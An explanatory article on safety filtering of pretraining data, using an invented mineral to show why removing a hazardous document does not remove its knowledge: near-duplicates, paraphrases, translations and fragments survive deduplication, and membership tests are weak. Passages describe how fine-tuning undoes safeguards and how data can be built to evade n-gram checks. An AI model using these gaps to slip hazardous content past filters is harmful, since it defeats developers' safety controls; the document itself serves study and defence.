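# Excluding a Hazardous Document Versus Excluding Its Knowledge from a Language Model

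## What does it mean for a document, or its knowledge, to be in a model?

Pretraining data filtering means removing unwanted text from the documents a developer trains a language model on. Developers filter for many reasons, such as removing duplicates and spam. They also filter for safety, hoping that a model trained on data without instructions for making a weapon will be unable to provide them.

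Information rarely appears in only one document. If a developer deletes a hazardous document from the training data, the model can still learn its content from copies, rewordings, translations and scattered pieces that remain elsewhere in the data. Developers therefore need separate evidence to establish whether a document was in the training data and whether the model learned its content.

### How a model learns from text

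A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, as repeated token prediction over a vast amount of text. The model learns facts this way as well as grammar. In one of the book's examples, a model learns a fact about literature by learning to predict the end of a sentence that names Virginia Woolf as the author of "A Room of One's Own". A user can retrieve the fact through the same mechanism by entering a question followed by "A:", since the most probable next tokens form the answer.

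Training needs a number for how bad each prediction was, and that number is the loss. For one token, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a text x of n tokens, it is the average over all of them:

L(x) = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sentence "Velsite turns blue when it is heated to 412 degrees" describes an invented mineral. A model trained on nothing about velsite, given the sentence up to the word "to", will spread its probability over many numbers and might give 412 a probability of 0.001. If 412 is a single token, the loss on it is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. Training on the sentence adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce its predictions, so that 412 becomes a little more probable in that position. If the probability eventually reaches 0.5, the loss on that token falls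 to about 0.7.

This procedure leaves only a set of small changes to the weights, mixed in with the changes from every other document, and stores no separate copy of the document. Any other text that makes 412 more probable after a mention of hot velsite has some of the same effect.

### Why developers remove documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It also lists removing dangerous knowledge as one use of data curation, the cleaning and selection of text before training. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier laboratories include basic data filtering in their safety work.

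A developer could instead train the model on everything and suppress the hazardous part afterwards. This works poorly for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them, that is, continue the training on text of their own choosing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have consistently undone existing protections. They hypothesized that a model that never learned the material in pretraining would be much harder to push into using it, and their filtered models did withstand far more fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also start from the premise that attackers can rapidly reverse unlearning applied after pretraining, while filtering the corpus offers more resistance.

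### One fact, several carriers

A developer who wants to keep the velsite fact out of a model has to find more than the original sentence. Here are that sentence and some other texts that could convey the same information.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | Velsite turns blue when it is heated to 412 degrees. |
| Fuzzy duplicate | Velsite turns bright blue when it is heated to about 412 degrees. |
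| Paraphrase | At a temperature of 412, samples of this mineral, velsite, take on the colour of a clear sky. |
| Translation (French) | La velsite devient bleue lorsqu'on la chauffe à 412 degrés. |
| First fragment | Velsite turns blue at the melting point of orrin. |
| Second fragment | Orrin melts at 412 degrees. |

A fuzzy duplicate is a copy with some words changed, added or removed, and a text and its fuzzy duplicates form a near-duplicate family. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but shares few or no word sequences with the original. The fragments are harder to filter. A document about the melting point of orrin, an invented metal, contains nothing about velsite, which gives a filter that checks documents one at a time no basis for removing it. A reader needs both fragments to work out the temperature.

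Made-up facts are easier to trace than real ones because a model could not have learned them elsewhere. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) therefore built *FictionalQA*, a dataset of news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about events that never happened. Since a model can still guess the answers to some questions about fictional events, they put each question to a strong model with and without the supporting document. For their multiple-choice tests, they used only questions that the model could not answer without the document.

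### Membership and knowledge

Document membership is whether a particular text was in the data a model was trained on. Someone who has the data can check this by searching it, but they need a rule for when two texts count as the same. Most published rules count some form of overlap in n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens), as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Different choices of n can give different answers about the same text.

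Knowledge presence means that a model can state or use the content of a text, whichever text it learned that content from. A closed-book question, such as "At what temperature does velsite turn blue?", tests for this because the model must answer from its weights, with no text supplied. If a user pastes the velsite sentence into the prompt, a competent model will answer correctly even if its training data contained nothing about velsite. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge but could still use it when a prompt contained it.

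Knowing a fact is also different from being able to recite a document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish verbatim memorization, in which the model reproduces a training sequence exactly, from factual memorization, in which it can answer questions about facts it saw only inside documents. Models very often learn facts without memorizing any of the documents word for word, so failing to make a model recite the velsite sentence is poor evidence that it does not know about the 412 degrees. A document's membership in the training data can leave a much fainter trace than either kind of memorization. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that requiring a model to reproduce a sequence is a stronger demand than requiring its loss on the sequence to carry any trace of membership.

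Membership and knowledge can occur in any combination.

| | The model knows the fact | The model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The document was used** | The velsite sentence appears on hundreds of pages in the training data, and the model answers "412 degrees". | The sentence appears once, early in training, and the model answers "300 degrees". |
| **The document was not used** | The developer removes the sentence but misses its fuzzy duplicates, and the model answers "412 degrees". | The developer removes the sentence and everything else that carries the fact, and the model can only guess. |

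*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful evidence on documents that were used but not known. The researchers re-ran an official late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of many matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the institute's own released run, which was otherwise trained on the same data. One exposure raised a document's average log-probability by 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, which makes each token about 2 percent more probable. Much of this effect faded with further training. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of roughly 24,000 updates, at most 21 percent of the measured peak remained at the end. The researchers did not test the model on the documents' contents, so these results do not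 prove that it failed to learn their facts, but they make it plausible that a model can train on a page once and retain almost nothing of it.

A model can also have the knowledge without the document, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed directly. They trained a model and collected 50-token sequences that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them. Some were simple patterns, such as counting, which a model can continue without having seen them. But many had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, which is the more worrying case for a developer with a list of hazardous documents to remove.

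### Guessing membership from the model alone

An outsider usually cannot search a model's training data. Membership inference means judging from the model's behaviour alone whether a text was in that data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, stress that whether a specific record was in the training data is a different question from whether the model was exposed to similar content.

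Models tend to predict their training text better than other text, so a low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) describes the simplest version of the test, which computes the loss on a text and declares the text "in" if the loss is below a cut-off. Putting a minus sign in front of the loss gives a membership score, a number that is higher for texts more likely to have been trained on. The test then flags every text that scores above a threshold, which is the cut-off with a minus sign.

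Suppose a tester tries this on ten documents and then learns the truth about each.

| Document | Loss | Membership score | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 | −2.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.4 | −2.4 | No |
| 4 | 2.6 | −2.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.9 | −2.9 | No |
| 6 | 3.0 | −3.0 | Yes |
| 7 | 3.3 | −3.3 | No |
| 8 | 3.5 | −3.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 3.7 | −3.7 | No |
| 10 | 4.1 | −4.1 | No |

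With a threshold of −2.7, the test flags documents 1 to 4. Three of the five members are among them, so the true-positive rate, the share of used texts that the test flags, is 60 percent. Document 3 is a non-member, so the false-positive rate, the share of unused texts that the test flags, is one in five, or 20 percent. Raising the threshold to −2.3 removes the false positive but lowers the true-positive rate to 40 percent. With a threshold of −3.4, the test flags four of the five members but also three of the five non-members.

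AUC summarizes the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The five members and five non-members form 25 pairs. Documents 1 and 2 each score above all five non-members, document 4 above four, document 6 above three and document 8 above two. The member therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.76.

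A test can have a respectable AUC and still be nearly useless. In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.767, close to the toy example, by comparing the model with its twin that had not trained on the inserted documents. An outsider would not have such a twin. Even with this advantage, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the members when they set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the rest. Plain loss, which needs no second model, had an AUC of 0.519 on the same documents.

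Document 3 in the table shows part of the problem, which is that a text can have a low loss for different reasons. A standard legal notice may have a low loss simply because it is easy to predict. The velsite sentence can have the same loss, even though the developer removed it, if the model trained on its fuzzy duplicates.

### What "we excluded it" establishes

Developers' public statements about filtering mostly describe what they did to the training data. In the safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a typical recent example, the developer reports removing duplicate and near-duplicate sequences, scrubbing sensitive personal information, and filtering sexual and similar content, and promises detection tailored to individual harms in future. All of this may be accurate, but it doesn't establish what the finished model can answer.

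People want safety filtering to ensure that a model cannot supply hazardous knowledge to someone who asks for it, or at least not without a great deal of further training. Excluding the hazardous documents establishes only that the model was not trained on them. That leaves two of the four cases possible, since the model may or may not still know the fact. Even a flawless membership test would establish only that the documents were not used.

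O'Brien and colleagues judged their filtering by what the models knew. They removed documents that their filters flagged as related to biological threats, trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, and then gave the models multiple-choice questions about the subject. The filtering would count as a success if the filtered models knew much less than the unfiltered ones about the hazardous topics and about as much about everything else.

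## Why do near-copies survive removal, and what do they teach?

To delete a listed document from a training set, a developer needs a rule for deciding when two texts are the same. Most of the available rules come from deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text from training data. Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, whereas a safety filter should keep none, but both depend on finding the copies. If the rule fails to match a copy, the model trains on it.

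### Rules for calling two texts the same

The strictest rule requires an exact match. Comparing whole documents would miss a copy with one extra space, so developers usually look for shared passages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, counted any run of at least 50 tokens that appeared in two documents as a duplicate and deleted it from one of them. Developers of later training sets, such as RefinedWeb, did the same.

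A looser rule counts a shorter run of shared text as a match. Liu and colleagues count a text as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. Developers have chosen different lengths for the run. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for overlap with test questions, while Meta used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3.

The choice of n matters even when only one word changes. Suppose someone copies the velsite sentence, "Velsite turns blue when it is heated to 412 degrees", and changes "heated" to "warmed". The longest run of unchanged words is the first six, so a rule with n = 6 matches the copy but a rule with n = 7 misses it.

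Jaccard similarity avoids resting everything on a single shared run. It takes the set of n-grams in each text and divides the number they share by the number of distinct n-grams in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The velsite sentence has ten words, so it has eight trigrams (runs of three words), from "velsite turns blue" to "to 412 degrees". Changing "heated" to "warmed" alters the three trigrams containing it and leaves the other five unchanged. The two sentences have 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 distinct trigrams between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/11, or 0.45.

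Edit distance instead counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing this by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives an edit similarity. The "warmed" copy needs one substitution in ten words, so it scores 0.9.

Here are the results for four variants of the sentence, counting in words.

| Variant | Longest shared run | Trigram Jaccard | Edit similarity | Gives the right temperature? |
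|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velsite turns blue when it is warmed to 412 degrees. | 6 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Velsite turns bright blue when it is heated to about 412 degrees. | 6 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Velsite turns blue when it is heated to 300 degrees. | 8 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.90 | No |
| At 412 degrees the mineral velsite becomes blue. | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The false sentence is at least as close to the original as any true one on all three measures. The paraphrase in the last row states the whole fact but scores 0 on two of the measures. A rule with n = 2 would catch the paraphrase, because it shares "412 degrees" with the original, but it would also match nearly every long document in English, because such documents almost always contain "it is" or "when it".

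Rules of this kind compare strings, so they rely on similar strings carrying similar information. One alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, describe semantic deduplication as removing documents whose embeddings are closer than a set threshold. This could match the paraphrase to the original. But the sentence with 300 degrees would probably also be close, as would many harmless sentences about heating minerals, so the developer still has to choose a threshold and accept that it will miss some near-copies and remove some harmless text.

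### Searching a whole dataset

C4, a cleaned web crawl that many developers have trained on, has 360 million documents, or about 65 quadrillion pairs. That is too many to compute Jaccard similarity for each one, but MinHash can estimate it with less computation.

A hash function turns each n-gram into an effectively random number, and a document's smallest number becomes part of its signature. The original velsite sentence and its "warmed" copy have 11 distinct trigrams between them, and each is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two sentences have the same signature entry only if one of their five shared trigrams gets it, so the probability of a match is 5/11, which is their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate of that similarity from short signatures, without comparing the texts themselves.

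Lee and colleagues used 5-grams and signatures with 9,000 entries. With their settings, two documents with a Jaccard similarity of s become a candidate pair with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that a pair becomes a candidate is more than 99 percent at a similarity of 0.8, about 30 percent at 0.7, and roughly 1 in 16,000 at 0.45, the similarity of the "warmed" sentence. A candidate pair then counted as duplicates only if its edit similarity was above 0.8.

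The steep curve suits whole documents. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word article alters only five of its 496 five-word runs, so the similarity stays at 0.98 and the pair is almost certain to become a candidate. The method is much worse at finding a short passage inside a long document. Two 500-word pages that have only the velsite sentence in common, word for word, share 6 five-word runs out of 986, a similarity of 0.006. The 50-token rule also misses the match because the sentence is too short. So a developer can remove the listed page and every page that resembles it, and still leave the sentence that mattered quoted exactly on another page.

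Real datasets contain many near-copies even after cleaning. Repeated paragraphs had already been removed from C4, and articles with the same first 100 characters had been removed from RealNews, a collection of news articles. Lee and colleagues still found that 3.04 percent of documents in C4 and 13.63 percent in RealNews were near-duplicates. One group of near-duplicates in C4 had 250,933 members. Many of the near-duplicates in C4 came from templates and differed only in the names of places, products or dates, so a rule that requires identical strings could not match them. In RealNews, many were the same article on different news sites.

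Better deduplication reduces recitation. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original data. But reducing recitation is a weaker goal than removing knowledge, since deduplication is designed to keep one version of everything.

Deduplication can also make a later search misleading. Suppose a developer deduplicates the data and happens to keep a page with the "warmed" sentence and delete the page with the original. Someone then searches for the original sentence, finds nothing and correctly reports that the model never trained on it. But the fact is still in the data, and a membership test may even flag the deleted page as training data because it resembles the surviving one.

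### Retraining without the text

The best evidence on whether missed copies matter comes from a retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues. Their new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences. They ran the experiment at four model sizes, from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the weights adjusted in training). All four used OpenAI's early GPT-2 design and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.

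The sequences were the first 50 tokens of training documents. The smallest model could complete 76,648 of these openings and the largest 175,813. To delete the sequences, the researchers went through the training data with a 50-token window and removed every window that matched. The mildest version required all 50 tokens to match, while the stricter versions required only a shared run of 20, 10 or 5.

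The table gives the share of the deleted sequences that the new models could still complete.

| What the filter deleted | Training tokens kept | 304M | 774M | 1.6B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 50-token matches | 99.95% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Any shared run of 20 tokens | 99.4% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Any shared run of 10 tokens | 98.4% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
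| Any shared run of 5 tokens | 69% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, about 60,000 sequences survived exact removal, and about 1,650 survived the strictest filter. The shares that survived vary little with model size, but all four models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for a frontier model.

To find the causes, the researchers took two surviving sequences for each of the three milder filters, searched the training data for passages within 20 edits of them, and found near-duplicates of all six. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution was a typical case. One page quoted it without the words "speedy and public" and split "wherein" into two words, while another left out a comma and printed "state" in lower case. The filter had deleted the exact sequence, but the model learned it from versions like these. Six sequences is a small sample,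 but the researchers' longer random lists look much the same. After exact removal, these lists contain a lot of website boilerplate and some real content, including a definition of dyslexia that describes its symptoms.

The sequences that survive the stricter filters are mostly patterns, such as the alphabet, multiplication tables and numbered headings. To check this, the researchers tried the surviving sequences on the original GPT-2 XL and on a model trained on separate data, and asked a third model to judge which ones were patterns. All three measures rose as the filters got stricter.

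One survivor of the five-token filter, a list of American presidents with their terms of office, is harder to explain as a pattern because counting can't produce the names. The retrained model correctly filled in the end of John Adams's term, followed by Jefferson and Madison with their dates. It presumably learned them from other pages that gave the same facts in a different format. In the same way, a hazardous fact could survive the removal of every recognizable copy.

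Predictable text can inflate the results of any test like this one, especially when the completions are short. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by comparing Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a larger relative of the open model OLMo 2 1B, with similar passages from after its training cut-off. When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it reproduced the later passages about a quarter as often as the training passages. When it had to produce 50, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages and 0.04 percent of the later ones, and the single match behind the second figure was text that had in fact been in the training data. The 25-token completions of Liu and colleagues fall between these lengths and were selected because a model could produce them, so predictability probably accounts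 for a larger share of their survivors than it would among ordinary passages.

### Why no value of n works

In the table, choosing n = 5 brings the survivors down to about 1 percent but removes 31 percent of the training data, most of which had nothing to do with the sequences in question. About 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens contain up to 7 million runs of five tokens, and many of these are ordinary phrases that appear all over the web. A shorter list of texts would remove less unrelated data, but it would still remove some, since any hazardous document also contains ordinary phrases.

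Using n = 10 keeps nearly all the data but leaves more than twice as many surviving copies. No value of n removes every copy and spares everything else, because unrelated documents often share short runs of words and real copies often break up long ones. The velsite table shows the same problem, with the false sentence sharing a run of eight words and the paraphrase a run of two.

Someone could also exploit this on purpose. Using harmless target texts, including part of a news article, Liu and colleagues constructed training data that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with the target but still made a model reproduce it. An n-gram search is therefore weak evidence of what a dataset contains if its supplier has a reason to hide something. Liu and colleagues did not find this kind of construction in ordinary web data, where near-copies had accumulated as people quoted, reposted and reformatted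 each other's pages.

Their result also matters for unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something. Researchers usually treat retraining from scratch without the unwanted text as the ideal that methods needing less compute should imitate. In this experiment, the retrained model could still recite 40 percent of the text. An unlearning method could therefore match retraining perfectly and still fail to stop the outputs that worried the developer.

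Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-removal experiment with a more modern model and about six times as much training data. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, after replacing every passage that contained one of 1,000 memorized sequences. The same training run included nine other experiments, so they also checked that none of those had put the sequences back. The new model completed more of these sequences than the 40 percent in the original study. The paper gives the figure as 74.4 percent in its main text and "above 60%" in its appendix, and doesn't explain the difference.

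Many of the sequences that OLMo 2 1B had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist on the web in many slightly different versions. This may be why so many survived removal. A hazardous document with only a few copies would give the model less text to learn from, so neither 40 nor 74 percent is a good estimate of how often removal would fail for such a document. Both experiments still show that exact removal can fail on a large scale in realistic training data.

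### Does a near-copy count as the text itself?

Cooper and colleagues object to the way the original study describes its results. In their view, a model that reproduces the Sixth Amendment after training on a slightly different copy has memorized training data in the ordinary sense, and calling the passage a non-member only obscures this. They propose a definition of membership with a tolerance. Choose a measure of difference d and a limit ε. A sequence s is then a near-verbatim member of the dataset D if D contains any sequence y of the same length for which

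d(y, s) ≤ ε

Setting ε to 0 brings back exact membership. If d is the number of word edits and ε = 1, the original velsite sentence is a member of a dataset that contains only the "warmed" sentence. To make the original a non-member, the developer would have to remove every version within one word edit of it.

The disagreement is partly about words, because both sides accept that near-copies explain many of the completions. Liu and colleagues say that the surviving sequences are often members in practice under some other definition, and call for better measures of similarity. But the definition affects what an exclusion claim means. With ε = 0, a developer can truthfully say that a text was not in the training data even if the model can recite it. With a reasonable tolerance, the same claim would rule out the easiest way for the model to learn to recite the text, and an auditor could check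 the claim against the data.

Even with a tolerance, membership doesn't measure knowledge. At ε = 1, the sentence with the wrong temperature also makes the original a member. The paraphrase qualifies only when ε is so large that any sentence of the same length would. Cooper and colleagues were trying to define when a model has memorized a passage, and their definition suits that purpose better than keeping a fact out of a model.

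### How much does an altered copy add?

The retraining experiments show that near-copies can be enough for a model to recite a text, but they don't measure how much each copy contributes. Shilov and colleagues studied this using "copyright traps." A writer who suspects that developers are training on their work can hide a trap in it, a unique made-up passage repeated many times, and later test whether a model recognizes the passage. Deduplication would delete the repeats, so the researchers tried varying them.

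They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted ten versions of each passage into its own public-domain book. One version was always the original. In the other nine, they replaced a fixed number of tokens with plausible alternatives suggested by another language model. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters, for one pass over the books.

To test whether the model remembered the original passage, they divided its loss on the passage by the loss of a second model that had not trained on the books. This corrects for passages that are easy for any model to predict, and a low ratio suggests that the model trained on the passage. They then compared the 100 passages with 100 similar ones that they had left out, and calculated the AUC to measure how well the ratio separated the two groups.

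| What the model trained on | AUC | Longest run shared by any two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 | The whole passage |
| Original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 | 61 tokens |
| Original and nine copies with 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 | 42 tokens |
| Original and nine copies with 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 | 26 tokens |
| Original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 | 14 tokens |
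| The original once | 0.59 | None |

The nine altered copies add to the model's memory of the original. With 4 tokens replaced, they raise the AUC about nine tenths as much as nine exact copies would. Even with almost a third of the tokens replaced, the AUC is well above that for a single copy. The researchers call this mosaic memory, because the model seems to assemble its memory of one passage from overlapping pieces of several.

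The last column shows why deduplication would not have prevented it. Replacing 8 tokens lowers the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.84, but it shortens the longest run that any two copies share to 42 tokens on average, so the standard 50-token rule would typically leave all ten copies in place.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these numbers to safety filtering. First, every version of the experiment included the original passage once, whereas a developer who has removed a hazardous document wants to know what effect the altered copies have by themselves. The retraining experiments are better evidence on that point. Second, the model saw the books during a brief fine-tuning at the end of its training, with no later training to make it forget them. In ordinary pretraining, much of what it memorized might fade, as Banaei and colleagues found for documents inserted early in a stage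 of OLMo 2's training. Shilov and colleagues argue that the comparison between exact and altered copies matters more than the absolute level of memorization. They repeated the experiment with higher and lower learning rates, which change how much the model adjusts its weights at each step. The altered copies always produced slightly less memorization than exact copies and much more than a single copy.

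The researchers also looked for naturally occurring fuzzy duplicates in The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that each appeared between 32 and 1,024 times. Almost 15 percent had at least one fuzzy duplicate with a single token replaced, and almost 30 percent had at least one with up to four replaced. For a tenth of the passages, fuzzy duplicates with up to four tokens replaced outnumbered exact copies. The researchers searched only among passages that appeared at least twice, so the true numbers are higher. But because the sample contains only heavily repeated text, these figures can't be used to estimate how many near-copies a rare document has.

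The number of exact copies deleted can badly understate a model's exposure to a passage. For some passages in The Pile, deleting 32 identical copies would leave another 32 or more that differ by a few words.

### Wording and meaning

Shilov, de Montjoye and their colleagues later extended the work in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, published in *Nature Communications*. They report the same effect in major language models, where a fuzzy duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. They also report that fuzzy duplicates are common in real training data and that deduplication does not remove them. Matthieu Meeus, one of the lead authors, says in Imperial College London's plain-language account of the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, that the field had assumed it could prevent memorization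 by removing exact copies.

The later paper also examines whether a model remembers a passage better after training on texts with the same meaning or on texts with the same words. It concludes that memorization is "predominantly syntactic rather than semantic", that is, overlapping wording matters more than shared meaning. The earlier experiment suggested that meaning may play some role, since the AUC was higher when the replacement tokens fitted the context than when they were drawn at random. However, the difference was modest, and it was not statistically significant for larger numbers of replacements.

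This does not show that paraphrases are harmless. The mosaic memory experiments measure how well a model memorizes a particular sequence of words, and they did not test the model on any facts from the made-up passages. The retraining experiments also tested only recitation, and a model can learn what a passage says without being able to recite it.

The effect of a near-copy of the velsite sentence on a model's knowledge depends on which word has changed. A copy with "warmed" in place of "heated" still states the whole fact, so the model gets another chance to learn the temperature. A copy with 300 in place of 412 strengthens the model's memory of the rest of the sentence and makes the right answer less likely. The two copies could score about the same on a measure of memory for wording. "At 412 degrees the mineral velsite becomes blue" would score very low on that measure because it barely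 helps a model recite the original sentence, even though it states the same fact.

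## Can a paraphrase or a translation teach what the removed document said?

Suppose a developer removes the velsite sentence but misses a page that reads "Warm a piece of velsite and its colour changes to blue at 412 degrees". The important safety question is whether training on that page makes the model more likely to answer 412 when a user asks about velsite in words found in neither text.

### How a fact passes from one wording to another

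A model uses the same weights to process every sentence, so the training update that makes 412 more probable in the paraphrase also changes how the model handles "velsite", "blue" and "degrees" elsewhere. Part of that update helps only with the paraphrase's exact wording. The rest makes 412 more probable in other texts about hot velsite, including questions.

Word order also matters, because a model predicts each token from the ones before it. The sentence "At 412 degrees the mineral velsite becomes blue" trains the model to predict the mineral's name from the temperature, whereas most users would give the name and ask for the temperature.

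Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how knowledge transfers between wordings during training. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, and continued training them on their ordinary data, with added passages about invented subjects. One passage described a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. At every training step, they recorded the log-probability of a short phrase, such as "Zorgon's leadership", at the end of a sentence from the passage and at the end of a paraphrase of that sentence.

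In one condition, the model trained on the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps. In another, it trained on ten differently worded versions of the passage. The probability of the phrase jumped immediately after every exposure, then declined as the model trained on other text. This jump occurred for both the original sentence and its paraphrase, but it was larger for the original. The difference almost disappeared when the passages varied in wording.

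Identical copies caused larger jumps than varied ones, even on paraphrases, but the model also forgot more of what it had gained. By step 2,000, both conditions had led to about the same improvement. The share of the gain that the model kept fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of later steps doubled. A decay constant measures how fast this share fell. For the paraphrased sentences, the constant in the least trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.24 after identical copies and 0.20 after varied ones. In the most trained version, it was 0.21 after both.

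Varied wording had at most a small advantage in this experiment. For a developer, the rough equality is more worrying than that advantage, because ten surviving paraphrases may leave a model about as likely to produce a fact as ten surviving copies of the original, and the paraphrases are much harder to find.

Because models forget, a filter may still succeed when it misses part of the text. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that the gains from each encounter with a fact accumulate until the model can give the answer only if the interval between encounters is shorter than some threshold. Otherwise, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives, however long the training lasts. Removing most of the pages about velsite could therefore keep the temperature out of the model even if a few paraphrases remain. But the threshold is theoretical, and the researchers expect it to differ between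 kinds of facts. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than a 1-billion-parameter model, so results from small models may understate what a large one can learn from the same few pages.

### Why several wordings can work better than one

A model can predict a fact at the end of a familiar passage and still fail to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this difference by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They used templates to write a six-sentence biography of each person, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies, and fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people. They then asked the models about the other half, whom the models had seen only in the biographies.

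With one biography per person, the models reproduced the biographies' facts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions. The researchers then varied the wording and order of the sentences.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording but the same order | 41% |
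| Five biographies with different wording and random orders | 96.6% |

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a simple classifier could read each fact from the model's internal state at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent. The model had tied the employer to all the details before it, such as the birth date and the university, which a question containing only the person's name doesn't supply. When the model had trained on five varied and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly right after the person's name.

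The same thing could happen with velsite. If a page gives the mineral's density and hardness before the temperature, a model trained on it repeatedly may learn that 412 follows those two numbers. If other pages give the facts in different orders and words, the name "velsite" becomes the most reliable clue to the temperature, and any question about velsite will contain the name.

A hazardous document may be unsafe to leave in the data even if it has only one wording. The models in the main experiment trained only on biographies. When the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the training data from the beginning, the models correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one. Web data contains many questions and answers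 and many varied accounts of well-known subjects, so a model trained on it has probably already learned the general skill of extracting facts. This may be why the partly trained OLMo models, after hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, began to transfer a fact to a paraphrase as soon as they had trained on that fact.

### Reworded test questions in real training data

Research on benchmarks shows how easily rewordings get past real filters. Developers try to remove benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, from their training data so that scores measure ability rather than memory. This is much the same problem as removing a list of hazardous documents. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues found that widely used training data contains rephrased test questions, that standard removal methods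 miss them, and that training on them raises a model's score on the original questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, extended this work to a recent model. They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples so close in content to a test question that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, though the wording can be entirely different. For example, one benchmark task was to write a function that turns a nested list into a flat one, and a semantic duplicate in the training data did the same job with different code.

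They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The search covered a random 1 percent of the pretraining data and all the data for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Together these came to about 260 gigabytes. They computed an embedding for each text and each test question and compared texts with questions by cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. For each question in two programming benchmarks, they took up to 100 texts from the most similar 0.1 percent in each dataset and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decide which were semantic duplicates. A stronger model then checked the flagged texts.

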